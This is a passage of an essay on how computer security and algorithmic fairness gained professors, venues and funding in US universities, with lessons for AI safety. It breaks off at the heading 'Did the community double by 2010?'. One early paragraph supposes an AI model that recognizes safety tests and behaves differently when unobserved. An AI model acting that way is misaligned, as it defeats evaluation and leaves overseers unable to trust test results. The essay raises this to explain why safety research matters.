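# How computer security and algorithmic fairness gained university faculty, and what this suggests for AI safety

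## What does a research subject need before universities hire professors in it?

Computer security, algorithmic fairness and AI safety all concern harm that computer systems can do or suffer. The first two began with a few scattered researchers and later gained professors, conferences and doctoral students. Security took several decades to do this and drew heavily on US government money, while fairness had its own conference within a few years. AI safety is not yet as established in universities, and the other two subjects are obvious places to look for how it might become so.

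Computer security is research on protecting computers, networks and data from attackers. In one typical attack, someone enters a name longer than the memory a program has reserved for it, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory with instructions that the computer then runs. Security researchers design programming languages, hardware and testing tools to prevent such attacks.

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people and groups justly, and how to measure and correct injustice. Suppose a court uses a score to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and each score means the same thing for two ethnic groups, so that six in ten people with a 60% risk score are rearrested in either group. If the groups' overall rearrest rates differ, the score cannot also have the same rate of false alarms and the same rate of misses in both groups, unless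 it predicts perfectly. Fairness researchers prove results like this one and argue about which kind of equality a court should want.

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. A model that passes every safety test may have the aims its makers wanted, or it may recognize tests and behave differently when it is not being tested. Researchers look for ways to distinguish these two cases, for example by examining the computations inside the model.

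This work can be done outside universities, but a company can quickly close a research team, and a grant runs out after a few years. A professor can work on one subject for thirty years and train the people who carry it on. A subject is institutionalized when it gains lasting posts, venues, courses and funding that outlive its founders. Professorships are probably the hardest part of this to undo. Rules for creating them differ between countries, and the best figures cover North America, mainly the United States.

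### Who decides to open a post

A faculty line is a permanent, budgeted post for a professor that a department can refill when its holder leaves. A new hire on a tenure-track line usually starts as an assistant professor on a fixed term. After a review at about six years, they either receive a permanent appointment (tenure) or normally have to leave.

Departments depend on university administrators for the money to hire professors. Under Duke University's *Solicitation for Search Plans*, departments send their hiring requests to a dean, who ranks and merges them. The provost, the university's chief academic officer, must then authorize any search for a regular professor before it starts. The yearly plan in Miami University's *Hiring Procedures for Tenured and Tenure-Track Faculty* also includes a target for start-up costs where a post needs them. Under Texas Tech University's *Application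 for Funding a Faculty Line* (2025), a department in the college of arts and sciences that loses a professor does not automatically keep the funding and must apply for the post again.

The department has more say over the post's subject. Under Florida State University's *Bylaws of the Department of Computer Science*, a committee of three tenured professors must approve the focus areas for hiring. If the committee and the chair cannot agree, a majority of the voting faculty can approve the areas instead. A recruiting committee then ranks applicants and chooses whom to interview, and the chair polls the tenure-track faculty before recommending anyone to the dean. Professors have less formal power under the University of Virginia's *Department of Computer Science Bylaws*, where their votes on candidates are only advice to the search committee and the chair chooses from that committee's list.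 At the University of California, all tenured professors in a department may vote on new appointments that carry Academic Senate membership, according to the UC Riverside Academic Senate's *Designation of Voting Rights*.

So a new subject needs support from two groups with different interests. The department's existing professors work on established subjects, and a faculty line (a funded position) that goes to a new subject is one their own areas don't get. Deans and provosts are responsible for the whole university and can favour a subject that the department would have ranked low. For example, the provost at Texas Tech routinely spends money from faculty lines on strategic hiring initiatives. A department can also show interest in a subject without reserving a position for it. The University of Texas at Arlington's *Open Faculty Positions in the Computer Science and Engineering Department*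 invited applicants from every area for fall 2026 but named cybersecurity among the fields of interest. This gives security researchers a small advantage but doesn't guarantee that the department will hire one.

Faculty positions have recently become scarcer. The Computing Research Association (CRA) represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies. Its *Faculty Growth & Attrition* tracks 89 departments that reported faculty numbers every year from 2020 to 2025. In the last of those years, the number of assistant professors in these departments fell by 6.6%, associate professors by 1.1% and full professors by 5.4%. It was the first year of the period in which all three ranks shrank. Departments still expected to employ 11.5% more assistant professors a year later. That may be optimistic, because CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* also found that new bachelor's enrollments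 in computer science had fallen by 12.9%, and a department with fewer students to teach has a weaker case for hiring.

### What a tenure review counts

Only tenured professors vote on tenure at Florida State. They look for research that has already won national recognition, as shown by citations, invited talks, grants and letters from distinguished outside experts. The candidate should also have worked successfully with graduate students. In their bylaws, the professors call tenure "the means by which the department controls its long-term growth and direction". A good researcher therefore has reason to worry if the department does not want more people in their subject.

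Outside letters are harder to get in a small subject. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers*, a CRA report by Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025), recommends around three letters for hiring and four or five for promotion. If a subject has only a handful of professors in the country, and the candidate has written papers with half of them, four independent letters are hard to find. The report also recommends that universities accept some letters from industry and government researchers, which would help most in subjects where the experts work outside universities.

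A research subject also needs a venue, meaning a peer-reviewed conference or journal where its researchers publish and by which other academics judge them. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the main venues in computing are conferences, and that the competitive ones may accept fewer than 20% of submissions. Most of the professors who vote on a tenure case cannot judge the candidate's papers in detail, because they work on something else, but they can see whether a selective conference accepted the papers. Amato and colleagues call this indirect evidence "useful, but not definitive", since good conferences accept some weak papers and strong work can appear in obscure ones.

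When a subject has no recognized venue, reviewers at established conferences may find its papers off-topic, and a paper at a small new workshop may mean nothing to the people voting on hiring or tenure. A selective conference on the subject gives young researchers a credential that outsiders can recognize. Even computer science as a whole still has to explain its credentials to other disciplines. Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, for example, commit the department to sending the college's tenure committee the Computing Research Association's guidance on why conference papers count.

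Tenure rules can also make it harder for subjects that cross disciplines to gain faculty, because they often require national or international prominence in a single discipline. Amato and colleagues observe that interdisciplinary researchers may instead have a more modest standing in several communities, and advise departments to document in advance how they will judge such candidates. This matters for algorithmic fairness, which draws on law, philosophy and the social sciences as well as computing.

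### How a field reproduces itself

Once a subject has some professors, they can train the next ones. They win grants that pay for doctoral students, and some of those students become professors who do the same. Universities hire with this cycle in mind. In *Faculty Positions*, for example, Texas Christian University asks applicants to show that they can secure external funding and mentor students.

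The PhD pipeline, the route from admission to a doctorate, through graduation, to a research or faculty post, is slow and loses many people along the way. The median program awarded about 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor in 2025, according to CRA's *Doctoral Programs*. Among that year's graduates of US programs whose jobs CRA could establish, 61.7% went to industry and 32.2% to academia. Multiplying 0.45 by 0.322 gives about 0.14, so at these rates a professor sends one graduate into academia every seven years or so, and "academia" here includes jobs off the tenure track. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, and because the destinations of more than a quarter of the graduates are unknown. A fashionable subject may also attract more students per professor than average, but one that starts with five professors and relies only on their students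 will still take a long time to reach fifty.

The wait for a faculty job has also grown. The share of new assistant professors who had held a postdoctoral post, a temporary research job after the doctorate, rose from 15% in 2018 to 33% in 2024, according to the CRA figures that Amato and colleagues cite.

Industry pull is the loss of graduates and professors to companies that pay more or offer better resources. In computing, companies seem to draw people away mainly at graduation. Of the faculty departures that departments reported to CRA for 2025, only 7.5% were to industry, compared with 39% for retirement and 38% for academic posts elsewhere. Companies may also draw candidates away when departments make offers. Departments filled 303 of the 388 assistant professorships they tried to fill that year. For unfilled posts of all kinds, the most common explanation was that candidates had turned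 down the offer (46%, compared with 21% for finding nobody suitable). Some of those candidates presumably chose companies and others chose rival universities.

A subject can gain professors in two other ways, both of which can be much faster than training them. One is conversion, in which a professor already appointed in another subject moves into the new one. This requires no new position, search or vote. A tenured professor of machine learning can take up fairness next term and bring along students, a reputation and perhaps a grant. But conversion does not secure the post for the new subject. When the professor retires, colleagues may still see the post as a machine learning position and hire for that.

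Departments can also hire people from other disciplines or from industry. A joint appointment lets a university split a professor's funding and duties between two departments, such as computer science and philosophy. At Virginia, joint appointments normally run for three years at a time, and the computer science faculty must vote in favour of giving one in their department to a professor from another. Of the new hires that departments reported to CRA in 2025, 13% came from industry, but most of those took posts off the tenure track.

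### What sociologists say about new fields

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) is the best-known attempt by sociologists of science to explain in general terms when new subjects succeed. It treats a new field as something like a social movement, in which people organize to change what their colleagues study, against some resistance. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014) sets out the theory's four propositions. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are unhappy with the direction of their field. It is more likely to succeed when it has resources such as funding, jobs, equipment and prestige, and when it has places where members can repeatedly meet potential recruits. Its success also depends on whether members present their ideas in terms that relate to the field's existing concerns.

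In a computer science department, these conditions would be eminent professors who take up the subject, grants and open faculty positions, laboratories and courses where students meet it early, and a description of the problem that other computer scientists recognize as computer science. In the theory, jobs are a cause of success, but faculty positions are also the success to be explained, so it is easy to argue in a circle. The useful version of the claim is that a few early positions make later ones more likely.

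*Institutional Context and Growth of New Research Fields* (Jappe and Heinze, 2016) links the growth of new research to conditions at the universities themselves. It compares how quickly state universities in Germany and the United States built up research after two Nobel Prize-winning breakthroughs of the 1980s. Expansion was associated with growth in the number of professors and in basic funding, a high share of professors among the scientific staff, and a high share of grant funding. German public universities lagged their American counterparts by several years, according to a later summary from the University of Wuppertal (2026). The study covers physics and chemistry, and computing may differ, but it is plausible that a new subject gains professors more easily when departments are growing and nobody has to give up a faculty position for it.

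Frickel told Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI safety nonprofit, that the theory was still under development as a recipe for building a field. He was more confident that good ideas do not succeed on their own and that their supporters have to build networks and alliances.

### What the counts can and cannot show

Several signs of growth are easy enough to count: posts advertised, professors, doctorates, papers and conference attendance. None of them alone measures institutionalization.

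Job adverts show what departments say they want, which may differ from whom they hire. Wills (2024), in *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*, analysed adverts from 423 institutions for 865 tenure-track posts and cautioned that searches do not necessarily lead to hires in the same areas. A count of professors depends on whether it includes people who moved into the field from another and have, say, two papers on fairness. The number of doctorates awarded reflects admissions decisions made years earlier. In the departments that CRA follows, computer science doctorates reached a record 1,351 in 2025 while new doctoral enrollments fell by 15%. Papers can come from company laboratories that train no students, and attendance at events can rise because of people who stay interested for only a year or two. The most direct test would be whether a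 department hires another security professor after its first one retires, which a count taken in a single year cannot show.

Computer security and algorithmic fairness are of interest here because they grew. Even if both had eminent backers and early grants, that wouldn't show that these advantages lead universities to hire professors. Other subjects may have had the same advantages and faded, and looking only at successes would miss them. Frickel made a related point to Muehlhauser, that a detailed study of a single case reveals little about the wider forces behind new fields, and he wanted explicitly comparative research.

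Two successes can still show that a condition is unnecessary. If fairness researchers founded a lasting conference without the kind of government money that security had, then a field can establish a conference without such money. It might still need the money to gain many faculty positions, and the money might have helped fairness researchers start their conference sooner.

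## Why did computer security still have so few professors around 2000?

By the early 1980s computer security had a few doctoral graduates, a regular course at Purdue University and an annual symposium. Twenty years later, 23 of the leading American universities in the subject had a combined total of fewer than a hundred professors working on it. The military agencies that paid for most of the early research wanted a narrow range of results, and by the 1980s they gave little of the work to universities. Few students earned doctorates in the subject, and most of those who did left academia.

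Most of the figures for this period come from Eugene Spafford, a Purdue computer scientist who ran the largest academic security center in the US and was asking Congress for money. Other witnesses support his general account, but the counts are rough and mostly cover the US.

### A subject that the military paid for

In the 1960s people began sharing computers, and the US armed forces worried that a user with a low clearance could read someone else's secrets. The Pentagon's research agency, later called DARPA, paid for a secure operating system between 1966 and 1968. The Air Force, the Navy, the National Bureau of Standards and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, then funded security work too. Neumann, Bishop and colleagues recall in *Reflections on the 30th Anniversary of the IEEE Symposium* that these agencies were almost the only funders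 of security research before 1980.

One of the best-known results was the Bell-La Padula model, a set of rules for keeping secrets in a computer. Every user and file has a level, such as "secret" or "top secret". Users may not read files above their level. They also may not write to files below it, because they could then copy a secret into an unclassified file. Researchers could try to prove mathematically that a system obeyed these rules. But the rules don't stop someone from falsifying a bank balance or shutting the computer down.

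Dorothy Denning studied a related problem, how to track where information flows inside a program, and completed her doctorate at Purdue in 1975. She joined the faculty there and began a regular course in data security in 1981, according to CERIAS's *Ph.D.s in Cybersecurity* (2025), a short history by Purdue's security center. Infosecurity Magazine's *Dorothy Denning* dates her first security teaching to as early as 1975. Her teaching assistant, Matt Bishop, finished his doctorate under her in 1984 and later became a professor at the University of California, Davis.

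Denning left Purdue in 1983, when her husband, also a computer scientist, took a position elsewhere. She then worked at the research institute SRI International and the computer maker Digital Equipment, as Purdue University's *Dorothy Denning, 2006 Computer Science Distinguished Alumna* records, before becoming a professor at Georgetown. Given why she moved, industry does not seem to have drawn her away from Purdue. Sam Wagstaff, a number theorist and cryptographer who arrived in 1983, took over the course. When Spafford arrived in 1987, Wagstaff was the only other person in the department he knew of who worked on security.

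Computer security also had its own conference early on, but a venue evidently does not bring in professors when most of the research happens outside universities. Stan Ames and George Davida organized the first Symposium on Security and Privacy in 1980 for the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. It drew 46 people and produced no proceedings, according to IEEE's *History of the Security and Privacy Symposium*. The symposium soon grew, but less than 6% of the roughly 316 people at the 1988 meeting, or at most 18, came from universities, according to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). At a conference on operating systems in 1989, about 36% of attendees came from American universities.

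The committee blamed part of this on a change in military funding. In the 1970s the Defense Department had paid generously for basic research. In the early 1980s it set up the National Computer Security Center and put more effort into criteria for evaluating secure products. The NSA supported work at private centers such as SRI but seemed to give universities little. It passed some of the money through other agencies and asked some recipients not to reveal its source, so the committee could not work out how much universities received, and professors presumably got less credit for grants their colleagues didn't know about.

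Secrecy also hindered publishing. In 1988 Clark Weissman presented a paper on Blacker, a military encryption system, at the symposium, but it could not appear in the proceedings until it was cleared in 1992. A four-year wait would take up most of an assistant professor's time before tenure review.

Military money also shaped what researchers studied. In *One View of A Critical National Need* (1997), Spafford complained that most research on whole systems still served military computers that held secrets at several levels of classification. Journals and conferences had grown up around this work and did not readily accept other kinds. He mocked Cold War doctrine for treating leaks as the only thing that mattered, whereas banks and universities cared more about accurate records and working machines. According to Spafford, the military even discouraged research in many of these areas because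 it feared someone would find ways into government systems.

Almost nobody but the military was paying for security research, so it would be unfair to blame the military for the whole shortage. But computer scientists who worked on ordinary commercial machines had little reason to find the results interesting, and they made up most of the departments that would have had to vote for a security hire. The National Research Council's committee saw growing work in Europe on proving programs correct, which governments there funded as industrial policy, but found no widespread interest in Japan in developing its own security technology.

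### Why cryptography did better

Cryptography, the mathematics of codes, had a more public conflict with the government. The NSA dominated the subject until academics began to publish important results in the 1970s. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the IEEE in a letter that publishing such work could break arms-export rules. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by Davida, then a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, but lifted the order within months, after protests.

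Cryptography grew at universities anyway. By 1991, according to the National Research Council, researchers were doing considerable work on cryptology and related mathematics, but few projects dealt directly with the security of whole systems. Cryptographers had some practical advantages, since they didn't need a laboratory full of computers or records of real attacks, and other theorists could check their proofs. In *An Interview with Eugene H. Spafford* (Yost, 2013), Spafford recalled that in the early 1980s everyone told him security was not an academic career unless he did cryptography or formal methods (mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification).

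Cryptographers and other computer security researchers did not mix much at first. During a systems session at the 1980 symposium, the cryptographers left to hold private discussions, and the two groups did not share a panel until 1982. Counting cryptographers as security professors would therefore make the field look healthier than it was. Spafford compared focusing on secure payment protocols to buying armored cars to carry checks written in crayon between people on park benches and merchants in cardboard boxes.

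### What the Morris worm changed

On November 2, 1988, a program written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, began copying itself across the Internet. It spread partly by overflowing a program's reserved memory. Infected machines became very slow as copies accumulated. Morris's father was a well-known security expert and chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center.

Spafford had been at Purdue for a year, and the department had hired him for software engineering and distributed systems. He set up a mailing list for people fighting the worm, analyzed its code and wrote a report on how it worked. Purdue mailed out more than 1,900 paper copies in six months, a record for the department. He then received invitations to speak, but his first doctoral students at Purdue worked on software testing, and he told Yost that people regarded his security work as a support function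 or a hobby.

This incident made as strong a case for new faculty positions as any single incident could. It was famous, it affected universities directly, and it showed that the danger went well beyond military secrets. But the institutions that responded fastest needed people to handle emergencies. Carnegie Mellon University set up a center to coordinate responses to attacks, and the Department of Energy created its own response team, but neither required a computer science department to appoint anyone. In 1997 Spafford described himself as the only full-time professor in the world with an active, day-to-day role in an accredited response team. He wrote that universities gave professors no incentive to do this work because it was unlikely to lead to publications or grants.

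The symposium did react to the worm, with a detailed analysis at its 1989 meeting. Neumann and colleagues think the dominance of formal methods may have begun to end at that meeting. But attitudes took years to change. In about 1992 Spafford submitted a paper on Tripwire, a tool he had designed and an undergraduate, Gene Kim, had built. Tripwire computes a short fingerprint of each file on a computer and raises an alarm if the fingerprint later changes, which can reveal that an intruder has altered the file. Spafford remembers a reviewer asking why they had submitted something that was already built and working. He was recalling a single review twenty years later, but his account fits what graduates told him in the 1990s, that experimental security researchers had more trouble than theorists getting published and getting tenure.

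Money for university research didn't follow either. The National Research Council's committee urged DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic academic computing research, to start security programs. Some of its suggestions would have paid for people to move into security from other subjects. The agencies could fund researchers to visit security groups for a year or two, give grants to people with no record in security, and run short workshops for graduate students. Six years later Spafford wrote that hardly anyone had acted on the committee's recommendations, and he recalls that the NSF had no real security program through the 1990s.

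Even a dean who wanted to hire a security professor in 1989 would have found few candidates. A student inspired by the worm to start a doctorate would have finished around 1994 or 1995. By then the worm was old news, and a department would have needed some other reason to hire that student.

### The first university centers

In 1992 Spafford founded COAST, a security laboratory at Purdue. Becky Bace, a research manager at the NSA, had paid for his early work on detecting intruders, and he used the results to win a DARPA grant for the laboratory. DARPA then wanted him to promise to try to find all intrusions. He refused because he thought this was impossible, since you can tell from a computer's records what someone did but not whether they meant to do it. He lost the grant after a year, with students still to pay. Sun, Microsoft and several telecommunications companies gave him money instead.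 By 1998 COAST was the country's largest computer security research group, with an annual research budget of $1 million, according to Route Fifty's *Purdue forges top cyber research center* (2011).

The laboratory grew partly by attracting professors from other fields. Spafford needed a way to search computer logs for a pattern of events with any number of unrelated events in between, and he found none in the literature. He asked Mike Atallah, a Purdue expert on algorithms, who didn't know of one either and became interested. Atallah later supervised doctorates in security. He could keep working on algorithms because there were new algorithmic problems in security.

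COAST was one of four recognized academic security centers in the country by the end of 1996. George Mason University had founded the first, which concentrated on databases and verifying users' identities. The laboratory at Davis came second and had seven professors by 1997. COAST had more than 35 students and almost a dozen professors, though only half of the professors had current research funding. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee announced the fourth center in November 1996, with three professors who worked mainly on cryptography.

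The subject's position in universities was still precarious. Spafford called several of the centers fragile, because their outside funding was erratic and companies kept offering their professors jobs. He was also under pressure from colleagues at Purdue, who preferred traditional computer science to his interests in privacy and the ethics of hacking.

Spafford's position changed after Georgia Tech approached him about running a new security center. Georgia Tech's provost decided that he would cost too much, but Purdue heard about the approach, and its provost offered him a university-wide center with space and start-up money. The center opened in 1998 as CERIAS, and the Lilly Endowment, an Indiana foundation, then gave it about $4 million. Spafford offered some of this as small grants to professors in other subjects who were willing to try security. Many stayed with it, and others, he said,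 "took the money and ran". The grants could pay for students and equipment but not for professors' salaries, and the foundation's money was gone within four years.

### Sixteen doctorates in five years

Spafford presented his case to the House Science Committee in 1997. He estimated in his paper that American and Canadian universities had awarded about 5,500 doctorates in computing over the previous five years. The four centers had produced 16 of these in security, or 0.3%. Only three of the 16 graduates had gone into academic careers, and eight were US citizens. He expected the centers to produce at most five doctorates a year over the next three years.

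Spafford acknowledged that the figure of 16 leaves out students who wrote security dissertations elsewhere, so it is too low as a national total. CERIAS later estimated, partly using an AI search tool, that five to ten security doctorates were awarded nationwide each year between 1988 and 1998. That would be 25 to 50 in five years, still less than 1% of all computing doctorates.

Companies paid well for the few people available. COAST's new doctoral graduates received offers of almost $100,000 a year, while the average assistant professor of computer science earned about $67,900, including summer pay. Someone with a new master's degree could expect about $70,000, slightly more than an assistant professor, without spending years on a doctorate. Some senior security professors received unsolicited offers of well over $200,000.

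Graduates and faculty also gave reasons other than salary. Many graduates believed a career in experimental security was harder than one in other areas, because grants were scarce and reviewers and tenure committees seemed to prefer theory. Large experiments also needed networks of machines, and few grants paid for upgrades or for staff to run them. Professors ended up doing clerical work and managing equipment, which their students noticed. Some graduates also thought academic work on security was futile, because consumers were uninterested and the government limited exports of cryptography. They expected to have more effect at a company.

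These were Spafford's impressions from conversations. He didn't count how many people gave each reason, so it is hard to say how many graduates would have stayed for more money. His proposals addressed several of the complaints. He wanted scholarships or forgivable loans for graduate students, and research awards that new graduates could use only by taking a tenure-track post. He also asked for several years of support for staff and equipment at the existing centers, money to build up other programs, and more help from industry. He estimated the total cost at $20 million to $25 million a year. CERIAS credits his testimony with inspiring later federal scholarships and an official designation for university centers.

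### The count in 2001

In October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, Spafford testified to the same committee again, this time with the endorsement of the Computing Research Association. *Statement of Eugene H. Spafford* reports what he heard from colleagues at 23 universities with some of the largest and best-known security programs in the country. Together, these programs had awarded 20 security doctorates in three years, and only a fraction of the graduates had wanted faculty jobs.

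These universities had on average three or four computer science professors working on security, or 69 to 92 in total. Other universities would add some more. But Spafford also said that only a few dozen professors in the country had a significant background in security research, so many of the 69 to 92 had probably come from other subjects or worked on security part of the time.

These professors were training very few successors. Twenty doctorates in three years is about one per professor every 10 to 14 years, while the median computing program in 2025 awarded one per professor roughly every two years. If three in sixteen of the security graduates became academics, as at the four centers in 1997, the 23 universities together would have produced one or two new academics a year. If 80 professors each have a thirty-year career, two or three retire every year. The three-in-sixteen figure comes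 from a tiny sample, but on these numbers the field could not have replaced its own professors, let alone grown, without bringing in people from other subjects.

The professors also had little money for students. Excluding those at two universities with large project grants, they averaged $105,000 each in annual funding, which paid for some equipment, travel and a few graduate students. That year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the Bureau of Standards, offered $5 million for research on protecting critical infrastructure. It received 133 applications and could fund nine, or about 7%. The Senate had already removed the following year's money from its budget, so some of the nine projects would have to end early.

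Short grants were a common complaint. Some of Spafford's colleagues were beginning to understand a basic problem after several years of work when the agency ended the program. Others couldn't find anyone to fund a new approach that would take several years to try. Bishop (2000), in *Academia and Education in Information Security*, also wrote that constantly searching for new grants drained researchers. Companies gave some money, but an assistant professor couldn't build a tenure case on the work they funded. They usually wanted a product soon and restricted what researchers could publish. A company might even stop a project once it had a prototype, because a proper evaluation could hurt its marketing.

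William Wulf, president of the National Academy of Engineering, told the same hearing that no funding agency had ever considered itself responsible for basic research on computer and network security. Computerworld's *Security experts* quotes him calling the research base "miniscule". But he doubted that the field could spend $100 million if it received it that day, according to Route Fifty's *More money is needed for cybersecurity, researchers say* (2001). His doubt seems right, because eighty professors used to spending $105,000 each would have spent about $8.4 million in total, roughly a twelfth of that sum. Wulf instead wanted a long-term commitment that would persuade serious scientists to enter the field.

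The growth of computer science in these years helped security less than one might expect, because security professors spent much of their time teaching basic courses to the many new undergraduates. Departments also ran short of space and gave security low priority when allocating it. Spafford told the committee that he and his colleagues had taken over storage closets and regularly broke fire codes to house their equipment and students.

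### Closed data and legal threats

Researchers who wanted to study real attacks also had trouble getting data. To test a method for spotting an attack across a large network, they needed millions of records of normal and abnormal activity. Nobody yet knew how to model real traffic well enough to generate realistic records. Companies and government agencies had real ones but considered them too sensitive to share. No experimental network was large enough to test the methods safely.

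Bishop ran into a milder version of this in his own teaching. In early 2000, after a wave of attacks flooded websites with traffic, the FBI's infrastructure protection center released programs that checked computers for the attackers' tools, but not the programs' source code, the readable form that programmers write. Bishop and a graduate student found suspicious phrases inside one program and had to analyze it on an isolated network before concluding that it was probably harmless. He would have liked to show his class the source code.

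Legal threats were a newer problem. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 restricts breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Security researchers often have to break these locks to check whether a product is safe. In 2001 Spafford told Congress that companies had used the law to threaten professors with lawsuits for publishing their research. He had cut back his own work on computer forensics, the study of evidence left on computers, because he feared arrest or a lawsuit. Patent holders had also threatened researchers, and professors could not afford to fight them in court.

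The copyright law came too late to explain why there were so few security professors in the 1990s. Closed data had been a problem for longer. It mainly affected experimental researchers, who already had the most doubts about getting tenure.

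## How did computer security become a standard part of computer science departments?

In 2001 the best-known American security programs had three or four professors each. By 2015 security was one of the three areas where computer science departments most wanted to hire, and in 2024 it accounted for 18% of the tenure-track posts they advertised. Over this period the federal government spent more on security research and students, but its main programs did not create permanent professorships. Universities paid for those themselves, largely in years when computer science enrollments were booming and departments needed more people to teach.

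### What the first programs paid for

The Lilly Endowment's grant to CERIAS, Purdue's security center, brought existing professors into security. The grant could not pay salaries, so Purdue had to fund any permanent posts itself. The center long outlived the grant, growing from Spafford and professors from five other departments in 1998 to more than 150 affiliated faculty members in 20 departments by January 2026. Affiliation is a much looser tie than a faculty position in security, so most of these people probably work mainly on other subjects.

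In 1999 the NSA began naming universities as Centers of Academic Excellence, to encourage more students to take degrees in security. The title endorses a university's program but does not fund salaries. It could still help a department keep a post, because a chair whose only security professor has just left can tell the dean that the university may lose its title without a replacement. I expect this argument to work best at universities without a famous research group.

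The NSF's Scholarship for Service pays for students' education in return for a period of government work. It supports faculty jobs mainly by filling security courses, which departments then need someone to teach. But it steers graduates toward government jobs, so it is an odd way to produce professors. Neither program offered anything like the research awards for new tenure-track professors that Spafford had proposed in 1997.

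Congress came closer to his idea in November 2002 with the Cyber Security Research and Development Act, which included traineeships for doctoral students heading for faculty careers. In the act, Congress found that there was too little long-term research money and too few outstanding researchers, and it told the NSF and NIST to set up programs. But the act only authorized spending, which Congress had to appropriate separately. According to the National Research Council's *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (2007), appropriations never matched the authorized levels. That shortfall is for the act as a whole, and the traineeships may have received some of their money or none of it, so the authorized sums don't measure actual support for future professors.

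The White House had backed the bill, but its own national cybersecurity strategy, released three months after the act, put little emphasis on research.

### Cyber Trust and its 390 proposals

The NSF's Cyber Trust program, which started in fiscal year 2004, funded professors directly, through research grants to individual researchers and university centers. All of the work was unclassified. In its first year the program received 390 proposals and made 32 awards worth $31 million, an average of just under $1 million each.

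These figures come from *Cyber Security* (2005), a report by the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee (PITAC), a group of computer scientists and technology executives that advised the White House. Security proposals to the NSF had a success rate of 8%, about a third of the agency's usual rate. The rate across the NSF's computing programs was 16%, so a computer scientist could roughly double the chance of getting a grant by working on something other than security. Most of the winners also got much less than they had requested.

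Reviewers judged at least a quarter of the proposals (about 98) worth funding, three times as many as the program could afford. This led to PITAC's main request, which was to quadruple the program's budget by adding about $90 million a year. Based on the reviewers' judgments, the NSF could spend that money on good research.

In 2001, William Wulf doubted that the field could spend $100 million. The response to Cyber Trust suggests the field had changed, or that he had underestimated how many people would join it for money. The $31 million covered 6% of what applicants requested, so they requested around $500 million. People ask for more than they need, and most of these proposals were not good enough. But PITAC also estimated that American universities had fewer than 250 active security specialists, well below the number of proposals. Some specialists will have applied more than once, but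 many applicants were probably computer scientists from neighbouring subjects who would have moved into security if they had won a grant.

The NSF later continued this funding under other names, first Trustworthy Computing and then Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace. That continuity may have mattered more to professors than the size of any one year's budget.

### Where the rest of the federal money went

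PITAC estimated that there were fewer than 250 specialists, many of whom lacked formal training or long experience in security. Spafford, who had long argued for more money, sat on the subcommittee that produced the study, but he was one of nine members, and most of the others came from companies and investment firms.

The subcommittee looked at every agency with a sizeable budget for security research. Many of them paid for work that a professor could not do or publish.

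| Agency | Security research budget, 2004 | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $40 million to $150 million | Very little long-term research, if any; more and more classified work |
| NSF | About $58 million | Unclassified research, mostly at universities, much of it long-term |
| NSA | About $50 million | About $3 million for universities, much less than in earlier years |
| Department of Homeland Security | $18 million | Mostly short-term work; about $1.5 million for long-term research |
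| ARDA, a research office of the intelligence agencies | About $17 million | About a third for universities |
| NIST | $9.7 million | Mainly short-term work on standards and measurement |

The range for DARPA is wide because of the data the government supplied. PITAC could say only that between 10% and 25% of federal security research money went to long-term civilian work, even after what it called lengthy efforts.

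DARPA had once funded a lot of open research with a horizon of more than five years, which helped build the academic community. By 2004 it was relying on NSF-funded researchers for basic advances and spending its own money on shorter-term goals. It was also classifying more of its programs because the military had started to see cyberattacks as a weapon. ARDA left most of its university research unclassified at first, but typically classified the results once they were mature enough to use.

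Companies were not going to make up the difference. PITAC argued that security products are hard to sell because nothing happens when they work. Customers had only recently begun to care about security, so software makers had mostly added features that people would pay for, and these often introduced new weaknesses. Companies' security spending went largely to patching and defending existing systems.

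### The case for stable, open money and for converts

PITAC wanted to at least double the number of civilian researchers in basic security by the end of the decade. It asked for more funding, and three of its recommendations dealt with what kind of funding to provide. Those three seem to me the most useful part of the study for anyone trying to build a field.

PITAC considered the stability of funding separately from the amount. People considering a move into a subject want to know that they will have a future there. A student who started a doctorate in 2005 would finish in about 2010 and come up for tenure in about 2016, so a generous program that might close in 2008 would have given them little reason to enter the field. PITAC also warned against penalizing program managers when some of their projects fail. Managers who are penalized for failures choose safe proposals with predictable results,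 and the committee did not expect such work to solve the hardest security problems.

PITAC also wanted the money to go to unclassified research. Most American academics have no security clearance, and many research universities regard secret work as incompatible with their purpose, so classified research trains fewer people per dollar. A professor who takes it on has less to show a tenure committee, and the results usually cannot go into commercial products, because selling a product exposes its workings to outsiders. PITAC accepted that some research has to be secret, but objected that secret work was growing at the expense of open work, even though the armed forces ran much of their communication over commercial networks and would benefit from better civilian security.

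A database researcher who wants to switch to security needs a grant to begin, but reviewers prefer applicants who have already published on the subject. In its recommendation on conversion, PITAC suggested sabbaticals and similar programs to give established researchers time to learn the field before competing for its grants. The National Research Council had suggested much the same in 1991, with little result.

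PITAC did not want the new money to come out of other computing programs. It argued that security depends on research in other areas of computing. Theorists find weaknesses in encryption, designers of programming languages can rule out whole classes of mistakes, and new hardware can enforce protections faster. Protecting those programs also had a political advantage, whether or not the committee had it in mind. Researchers in those areas vote on hiring in computer science departments, and they would have had good reason to resent a field that grew by taking their grants.

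Another PITAC proposal probably worked against the goal of doubling. To get research into products sooner, the committee wanted the government to encourage the graduate students and postdocs it funded to spend time in industry. This may well have helped products, but companies were already hiring away the few graduates there were, and they often hire their interns.

### Did the community double by 2010?

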